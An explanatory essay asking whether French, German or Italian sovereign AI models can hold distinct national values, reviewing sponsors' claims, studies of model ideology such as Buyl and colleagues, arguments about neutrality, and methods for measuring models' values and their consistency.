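# National values in sovereign AI models: can a French, German or Italian model hold distinct commitments?

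## What is a sovereign AI model, and what would national values in it be?

A sovereign AI model is a language model that a country or region builds or controls to avoid depending on foreign providers. France, Germany, Italy and many smaller European states now have such models, some built by companies and others by publicly funded consortia. The usual reasons for building them are economic independence, security and the quality of the model's French, German or Italian. Some sponsors also argue that a model that answers questions for millions of people conveys some view of what is good and how society should work, so a country that imports the model may import that view too. Judging this claim requires knowing what a language model is, which kind of sovereignty is at stake, and what it would mean for a model to have French, German or Italian values.

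### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses billions of numbers, called weights, to calculate which token (a word or a piece of one) should come next. It produces an answer by repeating this calculation for each token.

Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant using example answers and scores for the model's own answers. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model used in place of human judgment. Some developers also write a charter, a list of principles they use to score answers in training. After training, whoever runs the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message.

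### Five things "sovereign" can mean

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found people using "sovereign" for national language models, domestic chip factories and rules that keep data inside a country. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree that depends on how freely a country can make its own decisions about AI. They think complete independence is out of reach for almost every country, because a few suppliers dominate various things AI needs, from minerals and chips to models.

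It helps to separate five kinds of control, since a country can have one without the others.

Control of *computing* means owning or running the machines. This is the hardest kind of control for Europe to achieve. Even Mistral, the Paris company European politicians most often hold up as their champion, relies on American technology (Nolan, 2026, *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). The American chip designer Nvidia reportedly earns about $30 billion, 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

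Control of *data* concerns where users' text goes and who can read it. Control of *weights* means having the model on one's own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. In June 2026, a US authority blocked foreign companies' access to Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model of the American company Anthropic. Ermisch (2026), in *AI made in Germany*, quotes a German project leader who called the decision a wake-up call. Downloadable weights protect a user against such a cut-off, but only for the version already downloaded. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made this point in an essay of October 2026: "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, applies the same argument to Mistral, saying that a model from Paris is as foreign to a firm in Cologne as one from San Francisco, though it comes under a different legal framework.

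That framework is the fourth kind of control, control by *law*, which depends on whose courts and agencies can give the provider orders. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that American law still applies to European customers' data.

Control of *values* concerns what the model's answers treat as right, and a country could have the other four kinds of control without it. A French company might run a model on French machines, under French law, with all data kept in France, and the model's answers might still reflect the judgment of developers in California or Beijing. Mistral's product line comes close to this case. *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, a Mistral announcement of August 2026, describes sovereignty as control over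 models, where they run and computing capacity. In the same announcement, Mistral adds GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to its platform. That choice is consistent with sovereignty as control of weights and location, but it would need some explaining if sovereignty meant control of values.

The question of national values concerns only this fifth kind of control, which policy papers often don't separate from the others. Tanner and colleagues, for instance, list four common arguments for AI sovereignty, one of which is that models should reflect "local language, law, and norms". A model can learn a language and a body of law as subject matter, but norms are harder because a model can describe a norm perfectly without ever following it in its answers.

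### The European models and what their sponsors say about values

#### France

Mistral is by far the largest of the European projects. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in April 2023, and investors valued it at €21 billion in September 2026 (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026). The company presented its current flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and called it the strongest open-weight model outside China (Euronews, *What to know about Mistral's ML4*, 2026). The weights were available by the end of the month (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026).

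The best-known claim about values comes from Mensch's April 2024 interview with The New York Times, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*. He said that models were "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways", but he gave no example of a difference.

His public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, did offer one that same month. She told Paris city councillors that the founders had seen a need for models with a European "cultural prism", according to Ville de Paris' *Auditions d’acteurs du secteur de l’intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024). She said that an American asked who invented aviation would name Wright, while a French person would name Clément Ader, the engineer whose steam-powered machine briefly left the ground in 1890. She compared ChatGPT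 to a child of English parents who had learned French at school, and Mistral's model to a child with one French parent, one English, one Spanish and so on, who had spoken the languages from the start. The aviation example illustrates well why training text matters, but it is a rather weak illustration of values, since the dispute over Ader is about history and national pride rather than how to live.

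Mensch returned to the subject on 12 May 2026, under oath, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he told deputies that AI shapes cultural representations, language and ethics, and that his company's models have "une certaine politique" (which can mean a politics or a policy). Without a European alternative, he argued, Europe would depend on choices made in the United States and China and their resulting biases. But he put this problem last, after the trade deficit and the danger of a cut-off, and said it did not directly concern Mistral, whose consumer business is not significant. When a deputy asked about the ethical limits on military uses, he answered that a company has no legitimacy to define the ethical framework by itself.

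By October 2026 the argument had moved further from values. Mensch's essay "Build or surrender" makes four points, according to Cornelißen's summary: Europe already pays American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion a year, the owner of a model sets the terms, open models solve only part of the problem, and states need systems they can inspect and keep. None of these points is about what values a model should hold. A plausible reason is that Mistral sells mainly to large firms and public bodies, and a shipping company that wants help with logistics has little reason to ask whose ethics the model has.

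In a white paper on European AI policy, Mistral calls for an AI ecosystem that reflects Europe's values. The closest it comes to naming one is a commitment to "human-centric" technology, which should remain a tool under human oversight. Its proposals on talent and the single market concern visas, doctoral funding and simpler company law. Mistral's *Do you have a Code of Conduct?* describes the company's code as setting standards for the firm and its suppliers in their business dealings. Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) covers users and content on the company's own platform and expressly excludes its open-source models, so any principles in it do not apply to the weights people download.

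#### Germany

Germany has two notable projects. The older is Teuken, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on text in all 24 official EU languages, which a consortium led by the Fraunhofer research institutes released in November 2024. The newer is SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), a consortium of six research institutes and two start-ups with about €20 million from the economics ministry. It trained its first model, Soofi S, on 27 trillion tokens in a Deutsche Telekom computing centre in Munich, starting in March 2026, and announced the model in June. Ermisch reports that the consortium was still preparing the general release in early September.

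When the project began, Wolfgang Nejdl, a professor at Leibniz University Hannover, said that models which "respect European values" were essential for trust in education, medicine and administration (quoted in Euronews' *Which European countries are building their own sovereign AI*, 2025). He spoke of European values rather than German ones, and did not say which he meant. Ermisch's case a year later rests on control of data, price, protection against a cut-off, transparency and good German. Transparency comes closest to a point about values, because users of the Chinese model DeepSeek cannot know what its makers may have censored, whereas SOOFI publishes its training data. Outsiders could search that data for a slant, but they could not learn from it which slant, if any, the developers wanted.

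#### Italy

The Italian models are smaller. A research group at Sapienza University of Rome released the first Minerva models in 2024 and presented them as the first family trained from scratch on Italian text, alongside English. In January 2025 Almawave, a listed Italian software company, released Velvet, which handles Italian and five other European languages and is aimed at business and public administration. Both developers promoted their models mostly for language and practical use, with much less emphasis than in France on protecting a national worldview.

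#### The European Union

EuroLLM, an EU-funded project, covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on its largest model, describes the aim as serving languages that existing open models neglect. According to the report, the developers built post-training data by taking public collections of questions, generating new answers with several open American and Chinese models, including Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, and using a reward model to pick the best. The reward model was Skywork-Gemma2-27B, which a Chinese developer built on Google's Gemma. English made up 60% of the resulting examples. No step in this procedure selects for a European view, though that does not prove that EuroLLM's answers are un-European.

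OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres that started work in February 2025, plans models in 35 languages. In its launch announcement, the consortium promised alignment with European values, which it tied to development under European regulation.

Elsewhere in Europe, national models have almost become symbols of statehood. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, reports that Serbia's head of e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty". Spain set aside €1 billion over five years for its languages, partly to win the market for AI services in Latin America. Kayser-Bril also notes that the modern map poorly fits the 18th-century idea, associated with the philosopher Johann Gottfried von Herder, that every nation is one people with its own language. This is a difficulty for national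 models because Belgians, Swiss and Québécois also write in French, so training a model mainly on French-language text does not make it a model of France.

The sponsors of these projects invoke European values far more often than national ones, and they rarely say what the values are. The exception among Europe's publicly funded models is the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers wrote a charter.

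### Three levels at which a model could be national

Suppose someone asks a model whether a pupil may wear a headscarf at school. The model's answer could be French at three levels.

The first is **national knowledge**, which is the information a model has about a country's language, history, law and customs, regardless of which values its answers support. A model with this knowledge can explain that French law bars pupils in state schools from wearing conspicuous religious signs, and that the rule is based on *laïcité*, the French principle of secularism. An American or Chinese model trained on enough French law can do the same. Much of what buyers want from a national model, such as reliable contract analysis or letters to the tax office, falls into this category.

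The second is **expressed stance**, the position an answer takes on a disputed question, either openly or through its tone and choice of arguments. Suppose the user then asks whether the French rule is a good one. One model might answer that a state school should be neutral ground, where no pupil feels religious pressure from classmates. Another might begin with a girl's freedom to practise her faith and treat the ban as needing a strong justification. Both could state the law correctly. A model that sets out the two sides and declines to choose still expresses some stance, because it selects and orders the arguments and treats the question as one on which reasonable people differ.

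The third is **commitment**, a stance that stays stable across wordings, languages and pressure, and that guides answers to new cases. A model has no commitment if it defends the French rule when asked in French and criticises it when asked in English, or if it gives way as soon as the user objects. New cases are a harder test. Suppose a pupil wears a headscarf at home while following a lesson by video. The text of the law may not settle the matter, so the model has to work out what the rule is for. It might conclude that the rule does not cover the pupil's living room if the purpose is to keep the school neutral as a place, but be less certain if the purpose is to protect classmates. Either answer could express a French commitment, provided the model applies the same principle in the next case.

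These levels have different requirements. Knowledge needs good data and can come from anywhere. A stance is easy to produce, because a user can tell almost any capable model to answer as a French head teacher would, which researchers call steering, and a company can put the same instruction in a system prompt. If national values meant only this, France could write such instructions and would hardly need its own model. Mensch's 2024 remark is a strong argument for building one only if national values are commitments, meaning that the model's ordinary answers, without special instructions, would consistently differ from an American model's.

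### How researchers measure a country's values

Calling a stance French also requires some evidence of what people in France think. Researchers who study language models mostly take that evidence from two surveys and one psychological theory.

Every few years since 1981, the World Values Survey has interviewed national samples of people around the world about religion, family, work, politics and morality. Researchers often ask a language model the same questions and compare its answers with each country's.

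The European Social Survey has questioned people in a changing group of European countries roughly every two years since 2002. It allows closer comparisons among France, Germany and Italy on subjects such as immigration, trust in institutions and the role of the state.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, but rank them differently. He arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as tradition and openness to new experience, on opposite sides.

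## Does every model carry its developers' worldview?

The claim that France, Germany or Italy needs a model with its own values depends on a more general argument about language models. It has five steps:

1. Building a model requires many choices.
2. Some of these choices favour one view of a disputed matter over another.
3. No way of making the choices is neutral.
4. So every model carries a worldview, a connected set of beliefs about what is good and how society should be ordered.
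5. That worldview is its developers' own.

Some sponsors of European models use this argument to warn against importing foreign values. Governments with very different aims use it too. According to the Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia*, authoritarian governments say their societies should not have to accept the Western values embedded in AI systems.

Developers choose which texts to collect, which to throw out, which example answers to write and what to tell the raters who score answers. Some of these decisions plainly favour one side of a dispute. A developer who removes hateful pages from the training text has to decide where harsh criticism of immigration ends and hatred begins, and Europeans draw that line in different places. A developer who tells raters to prefer answers that respect personal freedom has leaned toward the pupil in the headscarf example, probably without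 thinking about schools. Other decisions, such as how many layers of calculation the model has, probably favour nobody, but the argument requires only that some decisions favour a side.

Showing that slanted choices amount to a worldview is harder, because a worldview has to be coherent. A model might describe trade unions warmly, Russia coldly and nuclear power in whatever tone its training text had, with nothing connecting the three. Users might still want to know about these slants. Finding out whether the slants of real models form a coherent view requires measuring them.

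### How Buyl and colleagues compared 19 models

The main evidence comes from *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), by a group based mostly at Ghent University in Belgium. They compared six American models, four Chinese, three Russian, two from Mistral, the German Teuken, and one each from Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They included no Italian model.

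Earlier researchers had mostly given models political questionnaires, whose results can change with the wording of a question. Buyl and colleagues wanted a test closer to ordinary use. They picked 3,991 people from a database of historical figures, all with some political relevance and with Wikipedia entries in the six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They asked each model to tell them about every person, in all of these languages that it officially supports. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude, for example, rated its description of Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked American surveillance documents, as neutral.

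This indirect method avoids asking models for their opinions, which many refuse to give. But each score reflects both how a model describes a person and how the same model reads a description. After discarding refusals, descriptions of the wrong person and other unusable answers, the researchers had 257,417 scores from 77 combinations of model and language.

To learn which ideas the models favoured, Buyl and colleagues linked people to 61 ideology tags, adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to classify party manifestos. Many tags come in pairs, such as support for the European Union and opposition to it. GPT-4 assigned tags to each person based on their English Wikipedia summary. Snowden's include human rights, civic-mindedness and criticism of the United States. Nobody systematically checked the tagging, and the researchers say that relying on English summaries may have given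 it a Western bias.

The calculation is simple. The researchers converted the ratings to numbers, from 0 for "very negative" to 1 for "very positive". For each combination *r* of model and language, and each tag *t*, they took an average:

μ(*r*, *t*) = the mean of the scores that *r* gives to all persons with tag *t*

Each combination has a profile of 61 averages. The researchers then subtracted the overall average of each profile and of each tag, so that a model that rates everybody highly would not appear to have unusual politics.

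Principal component analysis, a standard technique, can reduce such profiles to a map. It finds the mix of tags on which the 77 profiles differ most, then the mix that captures most of the remaining differences. The first dimension accounts for 54.7% of the variance (the total difference between profiles), and Buyl and colleagues interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. They interpret the second, which accounts for 11.3%, as running from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. The two dimensions leave out about a third of the variance.

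A single dimension accounts for more than half the variance, which suggests that models' slants on different issues are correlated, as the word "worldview" implies. But the method itself produces some of this correlation, because most of the people described have several tags. A model that describes Snowden warmly raises its averages for both human rights and criticism of the United States, even if nothing in the model connects the two.

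### What they found, and what it says about Europe

Both the language of the answers and the origin of the model affected the ratings. Answers in English, French and Spanish lay toward the progressive end of the first dimension, and answers in the other languages toward the nationalist end. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and multiculturalism. The researchers also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese, which combines the two influences. The people the American models rated much higher were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

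Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave higher ratings than other American models to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave higher ratings to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen rated advocates for sustainability and disadvantaged groups higher than its competitors did, while Baidu's model gave higher ratings to people associated with economic planning. American models therefore don't share a single worldview, and French models might not either if France had several large developers.

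There is little evidence on European models. Buyl and colleagues looked for differences among American models and among Chinese models, but not among European models or between European and American ones. They found that answers in English, French and Spanish are strongly correlated, which suggests that Western models are fairly similar, but this finding compares languages rather than developers.

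The study's first version, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), compared Mistral's two models more directly with the other Western models, all answering in English. It covered 17 models in total, in English and Chinese only. It found few significant differences between Mistral and the other Western models, and placed Mistral near the centre of that group. The differences hardly look distinctively French. Mistral's models gave higher ratings to people associated with culture and a national way of life, which might fit a French worldview, but also to supporters of China, and they gave lower ratings to supporters of the European Union.

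Teuken seems to be the exception. When answering in French and Spanish, it is a clear outlier on the map in the 2026 article, far toward the progressive end and high on the multipolar side. Buyl and colleagues point out that its developers explicitly wanted it to reflect European values better than models centred on English. If this result were solid, it would be the best evidence so far that a European project can produce a recognisably European model.

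There are reasons to doubt that it is. Teuken was among the smallest models in the study, and one of its discarded descriptions gave the Belgian footballer Romelu Lukaku the wrong name and birthplace. The researchers also report that it chose "very negative" unusually often when rating descriptions. Subtracting averages corrects for consistent harshness but not for erratic harshness, so Teuken may be an outlier partly because it was bad at rating. German is also not an official UN language, so the study never prompted the German model in German.

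The researchers collected all the models' answers between 11 November and 12 December 2024. Developers have since replaced these models, some of them several times, so the map shows the positions of older models. The method still works, and anyone could repeat it.

### Whose worldview is it?

The study's title says that models reflect the ideology of their creators. Showing this directly would require knowing what the creators believe, and Buyl and colleagues did not ask them. They recorded which company made each model and where that company is based, and they state that they did not try to identify causes. Their results fit the idea that developers' beliefs end up in models, but also several other explanations, which matter to anyone planning a national model.

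#### The training text

The best evidence that a model's worldview comes partly from its training text is that its answers shift with the language of the prompt. In the 2024 version of the study, 14 of the 15 models that answered in both languages moved the same way on the map when the researchers switched from English to Chinese. A company's beliefs stay the same when a user changes language, so the shift more likely comes from differences between the English and Chinese text the models learned from. Buyl and colleagues note that the differences between regions largely follow the regions' main languages. They suggest that YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, may reflect Russian texts more strongly than a model trained for many languages.

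If training text alone explained a model's views, companies that train on much the same web pages should get similar models, and to some extent they do. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with one axis for economic views and one for social views. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large all stayed in the left-libertarian quarter in English, Spanish and French. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues, who found 96.3% of models in that quarter, and presents the claim of Buyl and colleagues as the main dissent from the view that models converge. The two findings may be compatible, since models could agree on taxes and personal freedom, which is mostly what the Political Compass covers, and still disagree about Hong Kong.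 Each quarter of the compass also covers a wide range of views, so two models in the same quarter could still disagree considerably.

But text cannot be the whole explanation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after post-training. They wrote short stories about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' names and averaged the results, so that only a preference for one country would show. They measured this preference in log-odds, where 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour and +3 means about 20 to 1.

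Alibaba's Qwen went from −0.15 for China before post-training, close to no preference, to +2.91 afterwards. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model toward its maker's side, meaning toward China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. But seven is a small sample, and seven coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and the Chinese model Yi moved away from China. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that post-training may sometimes have exposed a preference the model already had.

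They scored Mistral's model at −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French, and describe it as a French model that becomes pro-French only when users write in French. They call this the only positive score for France among the finished models, but their table of results for French prompts lists Google's Gemma at +0.57. The two Mistral scores are also hard to compare, because the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers in English, against 60% in French. Even if we take the scores at face value, a preference for France that appears only in French counts against the idea that the model absorbed its founders' beliefs.

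#### The raters

In post-training, companies pay raters who are not developers to compare answers, and the model learns to produce the answers these raters prefer. *Personality testing of large language models* summarises research by Santurkar and colleagues, who compared models' opinions with those of American social groups. The models leaned toward the views of educated and wealthy people, most of all after training on human feedback. A company in Paris that hired raters in another country, or bought ready-made ratings, could end up with a model that expresses opinions none of its developers hold.

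Shifting a model's political leanings may not take many examples. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, and most came out left of centre. He then moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum by training them further on modest amounts of politically slanted text.

Developers can also adopt judgments that other companies' models have learned, as the EuroLLM team did by having American and Chinese models write and score its example answers. If EuroLLM has a worldview, it is unlikely to have come from its developers' beliefs.

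#### The law and the customer

Some of the values a model appears to hold may only reflect instructions it has been given. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examines two official texts that treat system prompts as something to regulate: the American executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also describes how the model's maker sets basic rules, a company that builds a product on the model adds its own, and the user may add more, often without any of them seeing everything the others wrote. A user who dislikes an answer cannot easily tell whose instructions are responsible. Neumann and colleagues doubt that such instructions control models reliably, so regulating them may have less effect than officials expect.

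A model's worldview may also come from its intended customers. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu's model differs from Alibaba's because Baidu serves the Chinese market, whereas Alibaba wants Qwen to beat Western models on international leaderboards. This explanation fits poorly with their paper's title, because it attributes the difference to what each company hopes to sell and to whom, and the engineers at both could have identical politics.

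#### What remains of the claim

In a weaker sense, a model's worldview is always its developers'. They chose the text, hired the raters, picked the market and released the model, so I think they are responsible for its views, much as a publisher is responsible for editorials he disagrees with. But we can't infer much about what those views are from who is responsible for them. Bladon and Bent make the related point that training a model to be helpful or harmless might change its preferences between countries as a side effect, and they cannot tell from their data whether such a change was deliberate.

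A French team would be enough to make a French model if developers' beliefs passed into models by themselves. But if a model's worldview comes mainly from text, ratings and customers, a French team that uses the same web pages, bought ratings and international benchmarks as everyone else should expect a similar model. An American company that wanted French customers badly enough could also change its text, ratings and benchmarks to suit them.

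### Can a model be neutral?

The remaining step, that no way of building a model is neutral, is especially important in the politics of sovereign AI because it seems to give a country a reason to want a model that leans toward its own values. If a neutral model were possible, the country could ask any supplier for one.

Buyl and colleagues accept that neutrality cannot be achieved, citing the philosophers Michel Foucault, Antonio Gramsci and Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, holds that politics always involves real conflict between opposed views, and that a democracy should let these views compete openly instead of hiding them behind a supposed consensus. She calls this ideal agonistic pluralism. Buyl and colleagues conclude that laws demanding neutral models invite political abuse. They would rather have developers disclose the choices that shape a model's views, and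 have regulators prevent monopolies. They add that their findings may persuade governments to support home-grown models, particularly where the main language has little training text. That last condition does not apply to French, German or Italian, which have plenty of it.

They also say their results can count as evidence for the philosophers' view, which is doubtful, because models could differ from one another even if a neutral point existed. Their method compares models only with one another and assumes no neutral point, so it could not have found one.

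Mouffe's ideal doesn't clearly support a national model either. She has in mind conflicts within a society, such as those between left and right or between believers and secularists. A single model with officially French values, used in every school and ministry, would add variety to the world market but might reduce variety within France.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) start from the same point and give more detailed reasons for it. They argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, that the middle between left and right is also a political position, and that silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They add that no one can foresee all the effects of an answer or read the intentions behind it. But their conclusion differs from that of Buyl and colleagues. They borrow from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the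 idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". No judge is perfectly impartial, for example, but some are much more impartial than others, and the difference matters to litigants.

A model could be neutral in its procedure, its aim or its effect, a distinction that *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) attributes to the American philosopher John Rawls. A procedure is neutral if one can justify it without appealing to any moral values. A policy is neutral in aim if it is not designed to favour one view of the good life, and neutral in effect if it leaves every such view as popular as before. Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible, because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others. A model that talks with millions of people surely cannot be neutral in effect either. Neutrality of aim is a more modest standard that a developer can at least try to meet.

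Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways of getting closer to neutrality, each with a drawback. For example, if a user asks whether France is right to ban headscarves in state schools, a model could refuse to answer, which favours neither side openly but doesn't help the user. It could avoid the issue by stating what the law says, which is more useful but can sound like approval of the law. It could set out every reasonable view, but the answer would be long and someone would first have to decide which views are reasonable. Or it could take a position and label it as one.

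Other methods apply to whole systems. A developer could make sure a model gives the same answer whoever asks, or match the model's views to each user's. The last of the eight methods applies to all the models in use together. If they differ enough, users can find opposing views even though each model leans one way. This is the only one of the eight that gives a country a reason to build a model with its own slant, and it works only if people consult more than one model.

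Tests suggest that neutrality comes in degrees, as Raz says. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, it became considerably less partial, though not neutral. Its preference for China fell by 56% when they asked which country had acted more justifiably, and by 36% when they asked which had acted less justifiably. Refusals can also be more or less even-handed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a finding by Urman and Makhortykh that Google's former chatbot Bard declined 90% of Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin and 19% of English ones.

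In both measurements, the researchers changed something that should make no difference, such as the name of a country or the language of a question, and counted how often the answer changed. They therefore didn't need to define a perfectly neutral worldview. This method works well when the two sides can be swapped, but much less well for the headscarf question, because no one can swap the school's neutrality for the pupil's freedom and expect the same answer. On that question, a developer can present both arguments fairly, but a model that has to recommend something must give one of them more weight.

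## Can a model have values, and how are they measured?

### What it takes to hold a value

If a nurse values honesty, she will usually tell the truth even when a lie would be easier. Some philosophers think that holding a value, or any other attitude, just means having stable dispositions like this. Daniel Dennett argued that if we can reliably predict what something does by treating it as having beliefs and desires, it really has them. On the dispositional view, a language model values the neutrality of state schools if its answers keep favouring neutrality in the many situations where the question comes up.

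The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that valuing something also involves believing that it is worthwhile and being open to feelings about it, such as distress at losing it. A nurse who told the truth out of habit, and felt nothing when she caught herself lying, would not value honesty in this sense. Nobody has shown that language models feel anything, and researchers disagree about how well the models understand what they write. One could also require a model to answer for its lies, as a person who claims to value honesty must. A model can produce an apology, but it loses nothing by doing so.

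The main claims about national models depend only on the dispositional view. If millions of French pupils ask a model about the headscarf rule and its answers consistently lean toward individual religious freedom, the pupils will read the best arguments for that side more often than those for the other, whether or not the model feels or understands anything. So the worry about importing foreign values still applies, as does the hope that a French model would lean differently.

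Stable answers alone don't support stronger claims. Herblin-Stoop's comparison of Mistral's model with a child raised among several European languages suggests that a model could belong to a culture as a person does, which such answers cannot show. A ministry also could not justify handing decisions to a model by saying that it shares the country's values as a good official does. We trust officials partly because they have to explain themselves to a court and can lose their jobs.

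It is also unclear what would have the disposition. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a French value would belong to the assistant character, and the same weights could produce a character with other values. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) places the tested models somewhere between one stable character and many possible ones. It describes values as "manifested in" models and avoids saying that models "have" them.

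Even the dispositional view requires a model's answers to be stable. If they depend on trivial details of the question, the model has no disposition to call French or American.

### Three methods of testing

Most researchers use survey questions, usually from the World Values Survey or the European Social Survey, and ask the model for a number on the survey's scale. Thousands of residents have answered the same questions, so researchers can compare the model's answers directly with a country's. But the test is artificial, because people rarely ask a chatbot to rate something like euthanasia from 1 to 10.

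Other researchers **rate free text**, as Buyl and colleagues did with descriptions of historical figures. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, designed a version that needs no outside definition of left or right. They asked each model to write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then fitted a simple classifier to separate the model's "for" passages from its "against" passages. Where the neutral passages fall between the two shows which way the model leans when asked to be neutral, but only relative to its own "for" and "against" passages. A model that wrote a weak case against immigration, and neutral passages skewed to the same degree, could therefore be rated as balanced.

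The third method is the **forced choice**, in which a model must choose between two outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Researchers use thousands of these choices to calculate how much weight the model gives each outcome. They can then calculate an exchange rate, such as how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. Forced choices may reveal preferences that a model would not state openly, but they can also create preferences that it did not have before.

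### The alignment score

Survey studies often reduce the comparison to one number. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people. For each person and question, they calculated an alignment score:

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

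They averaged this over the questions to get a score for each person, then averaged those scores to get one for a country or social group.

Suppose people's answers to a question are spread evenly over a 10-point scale, with a tenth at each number. A model that always answers 5 is 2.5 points away from these answers on average, so it scores 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75. A model that always answers 10 is 4.5 points away on average and scores 0.55. The model that always answers 5 uses no information about these people, but it scores well because 5 is near the middle of the scale and so at most 5 points from any answer.

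The score also depends on how much people in a country agree with one another. If everyone answered 5, a model that always answers 5 would score 1. If half answered 1 and the other half 10, every answer would score 0.55. A model can therefore score lower for France than for another country just because the French are more divided.

The results of Wightman and colleagues suggest that moderate answers affect scores in practice. On the questions that all ten models answered, overall scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708) scored highest, and the researchers describe these two models as tending to answer at the midpoint. They also calculated scores for a hypothetical model that always picks the midpoint. They concluded that people's tendency to give moderate or extreme answers doesn't explain their main findings about countries and social groups, though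 it may explain part of the pattern, especially for those two models.

Models' tendency to give moderate answers causes a similar problem when researchers ask them to answer on behalf of particular countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that the answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. A high alignment score for France therefore means little unless it is higher than both the same model's scores for other countries and the score a model could get by always choosing the middle.

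### Do the answers stay the same?

#### Early results

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, with four permitted answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When the prompt didn't require a choice, five of the models picked a permitted answer once or never, and the highest rate for any model was about three quarters. Most earlier researchers had told the models to choose. Röttger and colleagues also tried this, using increasingly forceful prompts, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Some models then chose a permitted answer, but GPT-4 almost never did.

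They then reworded the question in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 14.

Asking for a blog post or an opinion piece changed the results again, reversing the majority answer on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so I suspect that much of the change comes from how the models tend to answer in each format rather than from a change of political view.

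Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and measured inconsistency on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to about 0.46 (a complete reversal). On related questions about the same topic, Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and 84 people averaged 0.29. Both were more consistent about women's rights than about euthanasia. When the researchers reworded a question, large models were about as consistent as people.

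Model size may explain part of the disagreement. The favourable result concerns models with at least 34 billion parameters, while Röttger and colleagues ran their rewording tests on GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

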